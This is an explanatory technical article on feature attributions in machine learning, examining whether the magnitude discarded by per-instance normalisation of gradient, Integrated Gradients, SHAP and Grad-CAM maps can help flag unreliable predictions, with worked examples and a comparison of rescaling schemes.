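# Sensitivity Information in Feature Attributions and Its Use for Flagging Unreliable Predictions

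## What is a feature attribution, and what does sensitivity mean?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, describing the part each input played in a single prediction. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the inputs are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over the image. For a model that judges loan applications, the inputs are items like income and existing debt, and a bar chart is enough. Developers use attributions to find out what a model relies on. Some systems also show them beside the prediction, in the hope that a person will notice when the model relied on the wrong thing.

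For an example in the lecture notes *Introduction to Computer Vision*, Birchfield (2026) trained a small network to tell cats from automobiles after stamping a white square into the corner of every automobile photo. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and only 63.0% on test images without it. On the marked images, the peak of one kind of heatmap (Grad-CAM, explained below) always fell inside that 5 × 5-pixel corner, revealing that the network used the square as a shortcut.

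To catch a shortcut this way, we need only the attribution's pattern, meaning which inputs score high relative to the others. So it is common to rescale each attribution separately before displaying it (per-instance normalisation). For example, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) divides each heatmap for its climate model by the largest absolute value in that heatmap. This rescaling keeps the pattern but removes the overall size, which in gradient-based attributions measures how strongly the model's output reacts to small changes in the input. It seems plausible that a prediction deserves less trust if tiny input changes alter it a lot, so the discarded size could serve as a warning. Testing this idea requires careful definitions, because the literature uses "sensitivity" for several different things.

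### Logits and probabilities

A classifier is a model that assigns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to one of several classes. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any real number. A fixed function then turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the function is the sigmoid, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Logits of 0, 2 and 5 become probabilities of 0.5, 0.88 and 0.993. With more classes, the softmax function exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The probability of the predicted class is the model's confidence. Some papers instead measure confidence by the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold at which the decision flips.

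Attribution methods mostly work on the logit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, adopt that convention, and so does Birchfield. The choice makes no difference to the pattern in the two-class case but a large one to the size. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i},$$

so switching from logit to probability multiplies every feature's gradient by the same factor. That factor is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A probability gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of 25 between a coin-flip prediction and a confident one, even if the logit is equally steep in both places. Anyone who uses its size as a warning is partly using the confidence again under another name.

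### How the main methods produce scores

Write $f(x)$ for the logit of the class in question and $\phi_i$ for the score of feature $i$.

Gradient saliency takes the slope of the logit with respect to each feature:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One backward pass through the network yields all the scores. Many implementations keep only each score's absolute value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that this hides whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

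Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model, this score is the coefficient times the feature's value, which is exactly the amount the feature adds to the output. A feature whose value is zero always scores zero, however the model uses it.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

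$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which divides a joint payoff among players in cooperative game theory. All features start out absent and are added one at a time in some order. The score for feature $i$ is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. The exact calculation needs an output for each of the $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, so implementations either sample or use the structure of a particular model type, such as decision trees. The user must also choose what "absent" means (a baseline value, or an average over other cases), and the scores depend on that choice.

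Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks. It takes the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids of activations, and weights each map by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map's activations. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. This produces a blurry heatmap whose values depend on both gradients and activations.

Integrated Gradients has a property that the plain gradient lacks: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline,

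$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, and other papers call it summation-to-delta or efficiency. It follows from the chain rule. As the input moves along the line, $f$ changes at a rate equal to the sum over features of the slope of $f$ in that feature times the speed at which the feature changes. Integrating that rate from baseline to input gives the total change in $f$. SHAP values also satisfy completeness. Gradient times input satisfies it for linear models but not in general, and saliency and Grad-CAM do not satisfy it.

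Sarpong and Commey give an example in which attribution and sensitivity differ. Let $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The output rises by 0.993 between the baseline and the input, and all of that increase is due to the only feature. But the curve has flattened by the time it reaches 1, so the gradient there is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along the whole path, including the steep early part, and returns 0.993.

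The user still has to choose a baseline, and different baselines can give different attributions, each correct relative to its own baseline. For $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature half the credit, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to $x_2$.

Completeness also limits what we can learn from the size of such an attribution. With a fixed baseline, the scores sum to the logit minus a constant, so the sum adds no information beyond the logit. The norm of the vector can add information, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum but not in the norm. For example, scores of +5 and −4 have the same sum as scores of +1 and 0, but their norm is about six times as large.

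### Sensitivity is not contribution

The formulas above measure two different quantities. Mamalakis and colleagues, who apply attribution methods in geoscience, illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose the output is $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$ and both features equal zero. The output is then 0 + 1 = 1.

Sensitivity is the change in output for a small change in a feature, which here is the partial derivative. For $X_1$ it is $\cos(0) = 1$; for $X_2$ it is $-\sin(0) = 0$. By this measure $X_1$ matters and $X_2$ is irrelevant. Contribution is the amount a feature adds to the output. $X_1$ contributes $\sin(0) = 0$ and $X_2$ contributes $\cos(0) = 1$, so the ranking reverses completely. The units differ as well: sensitivity comes in units of output per unit of input, contribution simply in units of output. (Gradient times input would give zero to both features here, because both values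 are zero. It is a contribution method with an implicit baseline of zero, and the input sits exactly on that baseline.)

The distinction also holds for linear functions. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model of total capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, for someone who has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. An extra dollar in $x_2$ adds almost ten times as much to the total as an extra dollar in $x_1$, but $x_1$ accounts for \$105,000 of the \$115,000. Which investment is more important therefore depends on whether one wants to change the total or explain it.

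Sensitivity is a more obvious candidate than contribution for flagging unreliable predictions, because it describes how the output would change if the input were slightly different. The norm of the gradient measures it as a single number. To first order, a step of length $\varepsilon$ can change the logit by at most $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$, so if the norm is 2, a step of length 0.1 can change the logit by at most about 0.2. Contribution methods also depend on the distance between the input and the baseline, so a large Integrated Gradients score may reflect large gradients or just an input far from the baseline.

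### Other uses of the word "sensitivity"

Below, sensitivity means the change in output per change in input, as in calculus. The same literature also uses the word in two other ways that are easy to confuse with this one.

One sense of "sensitivity" concerns the attribution itself. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for how much an explanation changes when the input is perturbed slightly, and defines max-sensitivity as the largest such change within a given radius. This usage continues in *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, which includes max-sensitivity among its robustness metrics. A less confusing name is explanation instability. For gradient saliency, the output's sensitivity to the input depends on slope, while explanation instability depends on curvature, so one can be high while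 the other is low. The function $f(x) = 100x$ is very sensitive, but its gradient is 100 everywhere, so the explanation is stable. For $f(x) = 0.01\sin(100x)$, the slope never exceeds 1 and the output stays within a range 0.02 wide, yet the gradient goes from +1 to −1 as $x$ increases from 0 to about 0.03.

The other meaning of sensitivity is an axiom for attribution methods, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(a). If an input differs from its baseline in only one feature and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in their example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output goes from 0 to 1. But the function is flat after $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the feature gets a score of zero. Integrated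 Gradients gives it a score of 1.

The name Sensitivity(a) is somewhat misleading, because the axiom is about contribution. At $x = 2$, small changes to the input do not affect the output, so the gradient of zero is the correct sensitivity, even though it fails the axiom. Zero might therefore be the right value to use when looking for fragile predictions.

Ancona and colleagues also define Sensitivity-n, a version of completeness for subsets of $n$ features. In medicine, sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches, which has nothing to do with gradients. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) use this medical meaning in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, where they report that one model's sensitivity for edema fell from 0.424 to 0.008 at a new hospital. The model missed nearly every edema case there.

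### Measuring whether a score finds errors

Failure detection is the task of ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without using the true labels. Any number computed from the model and the input can serve as the score for this ranking. Researchers then use labelled test data to check how well the ranking worked.

Take six invented predictions, each with the model's confidence and the norm of its logit gradient:

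| Prediction | Confidence | Gradient norm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.4 | correct |
| B | 0.95 | 1.3 | correct |
| C | 0.91 | 2.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.80 | 0.7 | correct |
| E | 0.65 | 1.9 | correct |
| F | 0.55 | 1.0 | wrong |

The failure-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks as safer than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. When ranked by confidence, all four correct predictions are above F, but only A and B are above C, so 6 of the 8 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A useless score would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect score would get 1.

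The risk–coverage curve evaluates the same ranking when only the predictions ranked safest are accepted. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Going down the confidence column, the risk is 0 after one and two predictions, 1/3 after three, 1/4 after four, 1/5 after five and 1/3 after all six. The area under the curve is the average of these six numbers, 0.186, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking has an area above zero, because full coverage includes the errors. With both errors at the bottom, the area is 0.089, and *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) recommends subtracting this optimum before comparing models.

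Researchers disagree about which summary to prefer. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) favours the AUROC because a more accurate model gets a lower risk–coverage curve even if its warning score is no better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) favours the area under the risk–coverage curve because it does reflect accuracy, which affects how many errors go undetected in use. The choice matters much less when comparing two scores for one fixed model, since the errors are then identical, but the measures can still differ slightly. Moving the toy list's errors to fourth and fifth place leaves the AUROC at 0.75 and lowers the area to 0.164, because the area penalises errors near the safe end more heavily.

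Ranking the same six predictions by gradient norm, smallest first, gives the order A, D, F, B, E, C. The AUROC is again 0.75, and the risk–coverage curve is identical, but the two scores catch different errors. Confidence ranks F last and C near the top, while the gradient norm ranks C last and F near the top. Flagging the prediction that each score ranks last would catch both errors with no false alarms, but adding the two ranks still gives an AUROC of 0.75. So a score that performs no better than confidence can still add information, but a poor method of combining the two can lose that benefit.

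Any new warning score must beat the model's own confidence, because confidence needs no extra computation and is hard to improve on. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes a threshold on the top class probability as a strong baseline, even though models tend to be overconfident. Confidence is far from perfect, though. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the margin was the best single score in five of six combinations of model and hospital, with an AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685 on the findings the model had flagged as present.

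A warning based on the top probability can miss confident errors, like C in the table. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) attribute part of this problem to the top probability being a single number. To first order, an input can change in any direction that leaves that number unchanged without affecting the warning. They also found that many detectors built on a network's internal features add nothing when combined with confidence, because the probability already reflects the class separation they measure. A gradient norm with an AUROC well above 0.5 could also add nothing, so it is more informative to compare confidence alone with confidence plus the gradient norm.

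## What is lost when each attribution is rescaled separately?

Per-instance normalisation discards the size of each attribution, and how much information this loses depends on what the size measured. The size of a raw gradient measures how steep the model is at the input, while for several of the most popular methods the size mostly repeats the model's score.

### Why no later step can recover the size

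Write $a$ for the attribution vector, $s(a) > 0$ for the number we divide by, and $N(a) = a/s(a)$ for the result. The usual choices of $s$ (the largest absolute value, the sum of absolute values, the Euclidean length) all double when every score doubles. In general $s(c\,a) = c\,s(a)$ for any $c > 0$, so

$$N(c\,a) = \frac{c\,a}{c\,s(a)} = \frac{a}{s(a)} = N(a).$$

Setting $c = 1/\lVert a\rVert$ gives $N(a) = N(a/\lVert a\rVert)$, so the result depends only on the vector's direction, not its norm. Rescaling preserves the direction because dividing by a positive number changes neither the signs of the scores nor the ratios between them. The attributions (2, 1), (200, 100) and (0.02, 0.01) all become (1, 0.5) after division by the largest value, and no later calculation can recover the original scores from the result.

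Rescaling a heatmap with 100,000 pixels removes one number in 100,000, so the picture still looks complete. The norm of the rescaled map can't replace that number because it measures how spread out the attribution is. After division by the largest absolute value, the norm is 1 if a single pixel has all the attribution and 10 if a hundred pixels share it equally.

Many statistics do not depend on the size of the attributions, even when it is available. Chapagai and colleagues drop a constant factor from their Grad-CAM maps and note that this changes none of their results, because the location of the peak and the share of attribution inside the chest are the same at any scale. Their study therefore tests whether the pattern of attributions can be used to find errors, but not whether their size can. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which compares heatmaps before and after randomising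 a network's weights, notes in a footnote that scaling every map to between −1 and 1 can hide distinctive properties of a method, such as the meaningful sum of Integrated Gradients scores.

### A model in which the lost size is only confidence

Take a logistic model with weights 3 and 1 and no intercept, so that the logit is $z = 3x_1 + x_2$. At the input (0.05, 0.05) the logit is 0.2 and the model is nearly undecided, with a probability of 0.55. At (1.25, 1.25) the logit is 5 and the probability is 0.993. Three attributions for these two predictions are:

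| Attribution | At logit 0.2 | At logit 5 | Change in norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability | (0.743, 0.248) | (0.020, 0.007) | about 37 times smaller |
| Gradient of the logit | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | none |
| Integrated Gradients of the logit, baseline (0, 0) | (0.15, 0.05) | (3.75, 1.25) | 25 times larger |

Dividing any of these six vectors by its sum gives (0.75, 0.25).

The 37-fold difference in the first row, which rescaling discards, comes entirely from the factor $p(1-p)$ that converts a logit gradient into a probability gradient. The norm here is $\sqrt{10}\,p(1-p)$, which falls steadily as $p$ moves away from 0.5. Ranking predictions by this norm is therefore equivalent to ranking them by confidence, and the failure-detection AUROC is identical.

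The last row changes in the opposite direction because Integrated Gradients scores sum to the logit in this example, so they grow as the model becomes more confident. A large Integrated Gradients attribution would then indicate a prediction that looks safe, whereas a large probability gradient indicates an undecided one. We therefore can't interpret the size of an attribution without knowing which method produced it and which output it explains.

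The logit of a logistic model has the same slope everywhere, so the norm of its gradient adds no information about individual inputs. In a neural network, the slope can vary from input to input. A network built from ReLUs is linear within each of many regions of the input space, with different weights in different regions. Suppose that the logit is $3x_1 + x_2$ in the region around (0.5, 0.5) and $30x_1 + 10x_2 - 50$ in the region around (1.5, 0.7). Both inputs then have a logit of 2, so the model is 88% confident in each case, and both gradients become (0.75, 0.25) after rescaling. If each input moves a distance of 0.1 against its gradient and stays within its region, the logit falls to about 1.7 for the first input and to about −1.2 for the second, where the prediction flips. The two inputs can be distinguished by their gradient norms, 3.2 and 32, which rescaling discards, but not by their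 confidence or rescaled attributions.

### Logit gradients with more than two classes

With several classes, the size of a logit gradient is less meaningful than the two-class example suggests. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits therefore changes no probabilities, but it shifts every logit gradient by $\nabla g(x)$.

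For example, suppose three classes have logit gradients of (3, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, 2). Adding $100x_1$ to every logit changes the gradients to (103, 1), (100, 0) and (99, 2). The classifier's predictions and confidence stay the same, but the norm of the first class's gradient rises from 3.2 to 103, and its direction changes too.

Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradient of the loss does not have this problem. Neither does the gradient of the difference between two logits, because $g$ cancels. The single logit of a two-class model is already such a difference, so the problem does not affect the logistic example. For a warning score in a multi-class model, the gradient of the difference between the top two logits therefore looks like a better choice than the gradient of the top logit alone.

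Nobody adds an arbitrary $g$ on purpose, and the logit gradients of ordinary trained networks are quite orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also act as a rough model of what inputs from each class look like. On that reading, a logit gradient shows how quickly the input becomes more or less typical of the class as it changes. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. Gradient maps became more structured and explanatory when training brought this implicit model closer to the real data, and less so when training pushed it away. If they are right, part of a logit gradient's norm reflects how typical the input is, which may have little to do with how easily the decision flips.

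### Complete methods

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning that their signed scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Sarpong and Commey attribute a similar property to layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network while keeping the total constant at every layer, and to DeepLIFT, which distributes the change in output from a reference input across the features. Rescaling each attribution separately removes this total, so a reader cannot tell whether the features together moved the logit by 0.2 or by 5.

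Completeness also sets a floor on the size. The absolute scores must add up to at least the absolute value of the signed sum:

$$\sum_i |\phi_i| \;\ge\; |f(x) - f(x')|.$$

When a prediction's logit is far from the baseline's, its attribution must be large, because its total size is at least the difference between the two logits. This holds even if the model is flat around that input. Any excess over this minimum comes from some features raising the logit while others lower it. That excess might be worth testing as a warning sign, but it measures how much the features oppose each other, and a model can combine opposing features without being sensitive to small changes in them.

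There is one case in which the size of a complete attribution does reflect the local slope. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods that are complete, that respect sums of models, and that give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. For a smooth model, they show that every such method returns

$$\phi(x) = \nabla f(x)\odot(x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

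where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The first term is the local gradient times the distance from the baseline. Under a further stability condition on the method, and with inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, the remainder has a norm of at most $L\,d\,M/2$. Here $M$ is the largest curvature of the model, $d$ is the number of features, and $L$ describes how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model.

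For a linear model, $M$ and the remainder are both zero, so dividing each score by $x_i - x'_i$ recovers the gradient exactly. For a mildly curved model with ten features, the result may still be close to the gradient. For an image with 100,000 pixel values, the factor $d$ makes the bound very loose. In general, dividing Integrated Gradients scores by $x_i - x'_i$ gives the average slope between the baseline and the input, which can be far from the slope at the input.

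### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is not complete in its usual form, but for a common type of network its total is again the class score, give or take a correction. Let $A_k(u,v)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at location $(u,v)$ in the last grid of features, which has $H \times W$ locations. Many image networks average each channel over all locations (global average pooling) and pass the averages to a linear layer with weights $w_k$ and bias $b$. The logit is then

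$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v).$$

The derivative of $z$ with respect to any one activation in channel $k$ is $w_k/(HW)$, whatever the location. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average of these derivatives, and since they are all equal, the weight is $w_k/(HW)$ too. Before Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, its map is therefore

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v) = \frac{M(u,v)}{HW},$$

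where $M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$ is the class activation map, the older heatmap that Grad-CAM generalises. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, derive the same equivalence. Adding up $M$ over all locations and comparing the result with the formula for $z$ gives

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b).$$

Suppose a 2 × 2 class activation map contains the values 6, 2, −1 and 1. They sum to 8, so $z - b$ is 8/4 = 2. The Grad-CAM values are 1.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.25, which sum to 2.25. This sum exceeds $z - b$ by 0.25 because Grad-CAM sets the −1, which is evidence against the class, to zero. Dividing by the maximum gives a heatmap of 1, 0.33, 0 and 0.17. If all four values in the class activation map were ten times smaller, $z - b$ would be 0.2, but the heatmap would be the same.

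Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the equivalence numerically on eight radiographs, where the two maps agreed to within 0.000016 against a peak value of 31.25. They describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarises. The location of the evidence is separate information from the map's size. Rescaling removes the size, which mostly reflects confidence, as in the logistic example, though the part set to zero varies from image to image.

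The rescaled map also invites a mistake about sensitivity. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, observe that a location gets a zero either because its value is negative or, if the rescaling also subtracts the minimum, because its value is the lowest in the image. Neither has much to do with whether the model would react to a change at that location. They propose a redesigned network whose attribution at each location is the joint probability that the class is right and that the decisive cue is there. These values sum to the probability of the class. The total finally has a clear meaning, and the meaning is confidence. (The redesign also costs about four percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, according to figures that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce.)

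If the layers after the last grid are nonlinear, Grad-CAM approximates them by a linear function around the current features, so its total need not equal the score. Its size still does not measure sensitivity to the input, because the gradients are computed with respect to the last grid, not the pixels.

### A score of zero does not mean that the model is insensitive

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete attributions do not in general reveal local sensitivity, even when they are not rescaled. The result covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

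A single feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0, so that Integrated Gradients returns $f(1) - f(0)$. Compare three models:

- Model A is zero everywhere. Its attribution is 0 and its slope at the input is 0.
- Model B falls from 0 to −1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.9, then climbs to +1 at 1.1. It passes through zero at the input, so its attribution is 0, but its slope there is 10.
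- Model C climbs from 0 to 5 by the time the feature reaches 0.5 and stays flat afterwards. Its attribution is 5 and its slope at the input is 0.

A has the same attribution as B, which behaves differently around the input, but a different attribution from C, which behaves identically there. The general proof uses the same idea. For any behaviour in a small neighbourhood of the input and any chosen score, we can change the function outside the neighbourhood so that the method returns that score. This requires a baseline at least partly outside the neighbourhood and a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ReLU networks of moderate size.

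The theorem concerns a test in which a user looks at a feature's score and guesses whether the output changes with that feature near the input. A correct guess that it changes is a true positive, and a correct guess that it does not is a true negative. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, in the worst case over models, the true-negative rate is at most one minus the true-positive rate, which a coin flip also achieves. So unless we know more about the model, neither a zero score nor a large one justifies a conclusion about local sensitivity. Liu and colleagues (2021), for example, drew such a conclusion in an analysis of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, where they took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

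Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that training tends to produce models well-behaved enough to make the worst-case theorem harmless in practice. They first consider a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the slope 25% to 50% of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether the absolute attributions identified the features that moved the output most. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did noticeably better than chance on images.

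The theorems show that we cannot justify using the size of a SHAP or Integrated Gradients vector as a warning of error by saying that it measures local sensitivity. The size could still help find errors, because failure detection concerns one trained model on one population of cases, where size could correlate with mistakes for some other reason, such as its connection with the score.

### Which methods carry local sensitivity?

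The raw gradient carries local sensitivity by definition. The probability gradient also carries it, multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which one can divide out. Taking absolute values does not change the norm. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value, so recovering the slope requires dividing by that value, which is impossible where it is zero. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which can fit a linear model to the outputs at nearby points, measure an average slope over a neighbourhood. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM do not, in general, carry local sensitivity.

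Even the raw gradient describes the model only at a single point. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, it can separate features that matter from features that do not, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. How small the changes must be depends on the model's curvature. If the curvature is at most $M$, the gradient predicts the effect of a step of length $r$ on the output with an error of at most $Mr^2/2$. In the earlier example of a gradient norm of 2 and a step of 0.1, the predicted change is at most 0.2. With $M = 10$ the error is at most 0.05, so the prediction is useful. With $M = 1000$ the error could be as large as 5, so the gradient alone gives almost no guarantee about how much the output will change.

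Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this concern into a general result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random noise. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, but informative if we also know that its gradients and curvature are small. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general, but informative about shallow ones. They suggest that developers disclose how smooth the model is, or show that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Using a gradient norm as a warning similarly requires either a bound on curvature or evidence that the norm detects errors in practice.

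One can also measure sensitivity without attributions, by running the model on many slightly altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works for any model with a known limit on its slope, but the number of evaluations needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features. Their example tests whether a 5% change in ten pixels can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, takes roughly 20,000 model evaluations, while computing a gradient takes one backward pass.

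## Which ways of rescaling attributions are in use, and when is each appropriate?

People who display, combine or compare attributions usually have a practical reason to rescale each one separately. The rescaling schemes all discard an attribution's overall size, but they differ in what else they discard. Some keep the ratios between scores, while others keep only their order. Some also shift the zero point, so that a feature with a score of zero gets a nonzero score.

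### The schemes and what each one keeps

The attribution of one case is $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$. In the table, "ratios" means that a feature with twice the score of another still has twice the score after rescaling, and "zero" means that a score of zero stays zero. In the clipping row, $q$ is the 99th percentile of the absolute scores in the same attribution. In the last row, set-wide normalisation, $C$ is a single constant computed over a reference set of cases.

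| Scheme | New score | Order | Ratios | Sign | Zero | Size across cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $a_i / \max_j \lvert a_j\rvert$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sum (L1) | $a_i / \sum_j \lvert a_j\rvert$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Euclidean length (L2) | $a_i / \sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Min–max | $(a_i - \min_j a_j)/(\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j)$ | yes | no | no | no | no |
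| Clipping | $\min(\lvert a_i\rvert/q,\,1)$ | of absolute scores, up to the cap | of absolute scores, up to the cap | no | yes | no |
| z-score | (score − mean) / standard deviation | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ranks | rank of $a_i$, divided by $d$ | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Set-wide constant | $a_i / C$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Min–max scaling and z-scores lose the sign because the original zero lands in a different place in every attribution.

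The L1 row uses absolute values because the signed scores of a complete attribution sum to a difference between two logits, which can be negative or close to zero. Dividing (4, −5) by its signed sum of −1 gives (−4, 5), which reverses the meaning of both scores.

To see the schemes at work, take two cases with the same pattern and a tenfold difference in size:

| Scheme | First case | Second case |
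|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 2, 0, −2) | (0.8, 0.2, 0, −0.2) |
| Maximum | (1, 0.25, 0, −0.25) | (1, 0.25, 0, −0.25) |
| Min–max | (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0) | (1, 0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| z-score | (1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07) | (1.60, 0, −0.53, −1.07) |
| Set-wide constant, $C = 8$ | (1, 0.25, 0, −0.25) | (0.1, 0.025, 0, −0.025) |

If these scores are gradients, the model is ten times as steep in the first case, and only scaling by the set-wide constant preserves that difference. Min–max scaling also gives 0.2 to the third feature, which does not affect the output, and 0 to the fourth, which lowers it. The z-score gives 0 to the second feature, although its original score was positive. Neither min–max scaling nor the z-score suits signed attributions if readers will take zero to mean "no effect".

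### Display

A screen can show only a limited range of colours, so a heatmap needs scores within fixed limits. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) follows SmoothGrad in summing the absolute values over the three colour channels, capping the sums at the 99th percentile and scaling them to between 0 and 1.

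The cap is useful because gradient maps often contain a few pixels with extreme scores. If one pixel scores 100 and the rest score below 5, dividing by the maximum leaves the map almost blank. Clipping makes the rest of the map visible, but it gives the highest-scoring 1% of pixels the same colour. In a 224 × 224 image that is about 500 pixels, and we can no longer tell which of them scored highest. Clipping is therefore appropriate for displaying a map, but not for calculations that depend on the largest scores.

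### Combining several methods

Attribution methods produce scores in very different ranges, which makes them hard to average. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) averaged heatmaps from seven methods. Of these, RISE hides random parts of the image and returns differences in probability between 0 and 1, while SmoothGrad usually returns small values around zero. PolyCAM multiplies activations and can return any positive number, so it dominated the average when the scores were not rescaled.

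Mahlau and Nolde then compared min–max, z-score, L1 and L2 scaling on 2,000 images, using two common quality measures. The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability rises as pixels are added to an uninformative image, highest attribution first. The deletion score measures how quickly the probability falls as pixels are removed from the original image in the same order. Min–max scaling had the best insertion score, and L1 and L2 scaling had the best deletion scores. The z-score was close behind on both, and Mahlau and Nolde recommend it as the best compromise.

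Both measures depend only on the order of the pixels. Min–max, z-score, L1 and L2 scaling all preserve that order, so none of them can change the score of a single map. They can change the score of an average of maps, because they determine how much weight each method gets. With min–max scaling, for example, methods that give high scores to many pixels, such as Grad-CAM and RISE, contribute more than the others. The experiment therefore helps show how to weight methods within one image, but it does not show whether size differences between images are worth keeping.

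Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, balance the methods more strongly by mapping the scores of every heatmap onto a standard normal distribution, preserving their order. They then average the heatmaps pixel by pixel. The mapping gives every method the same distribution of scores, but it does not preserve the zero point or the ratios between scores.

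If differences between cases matter, we can instead divide each method's scores by a constant that is specific to the method but the same for every case in the set. This brings the methods into a similar range overall, and a case with unusually large gradients still stands out in the average.

### Scoring the pattern

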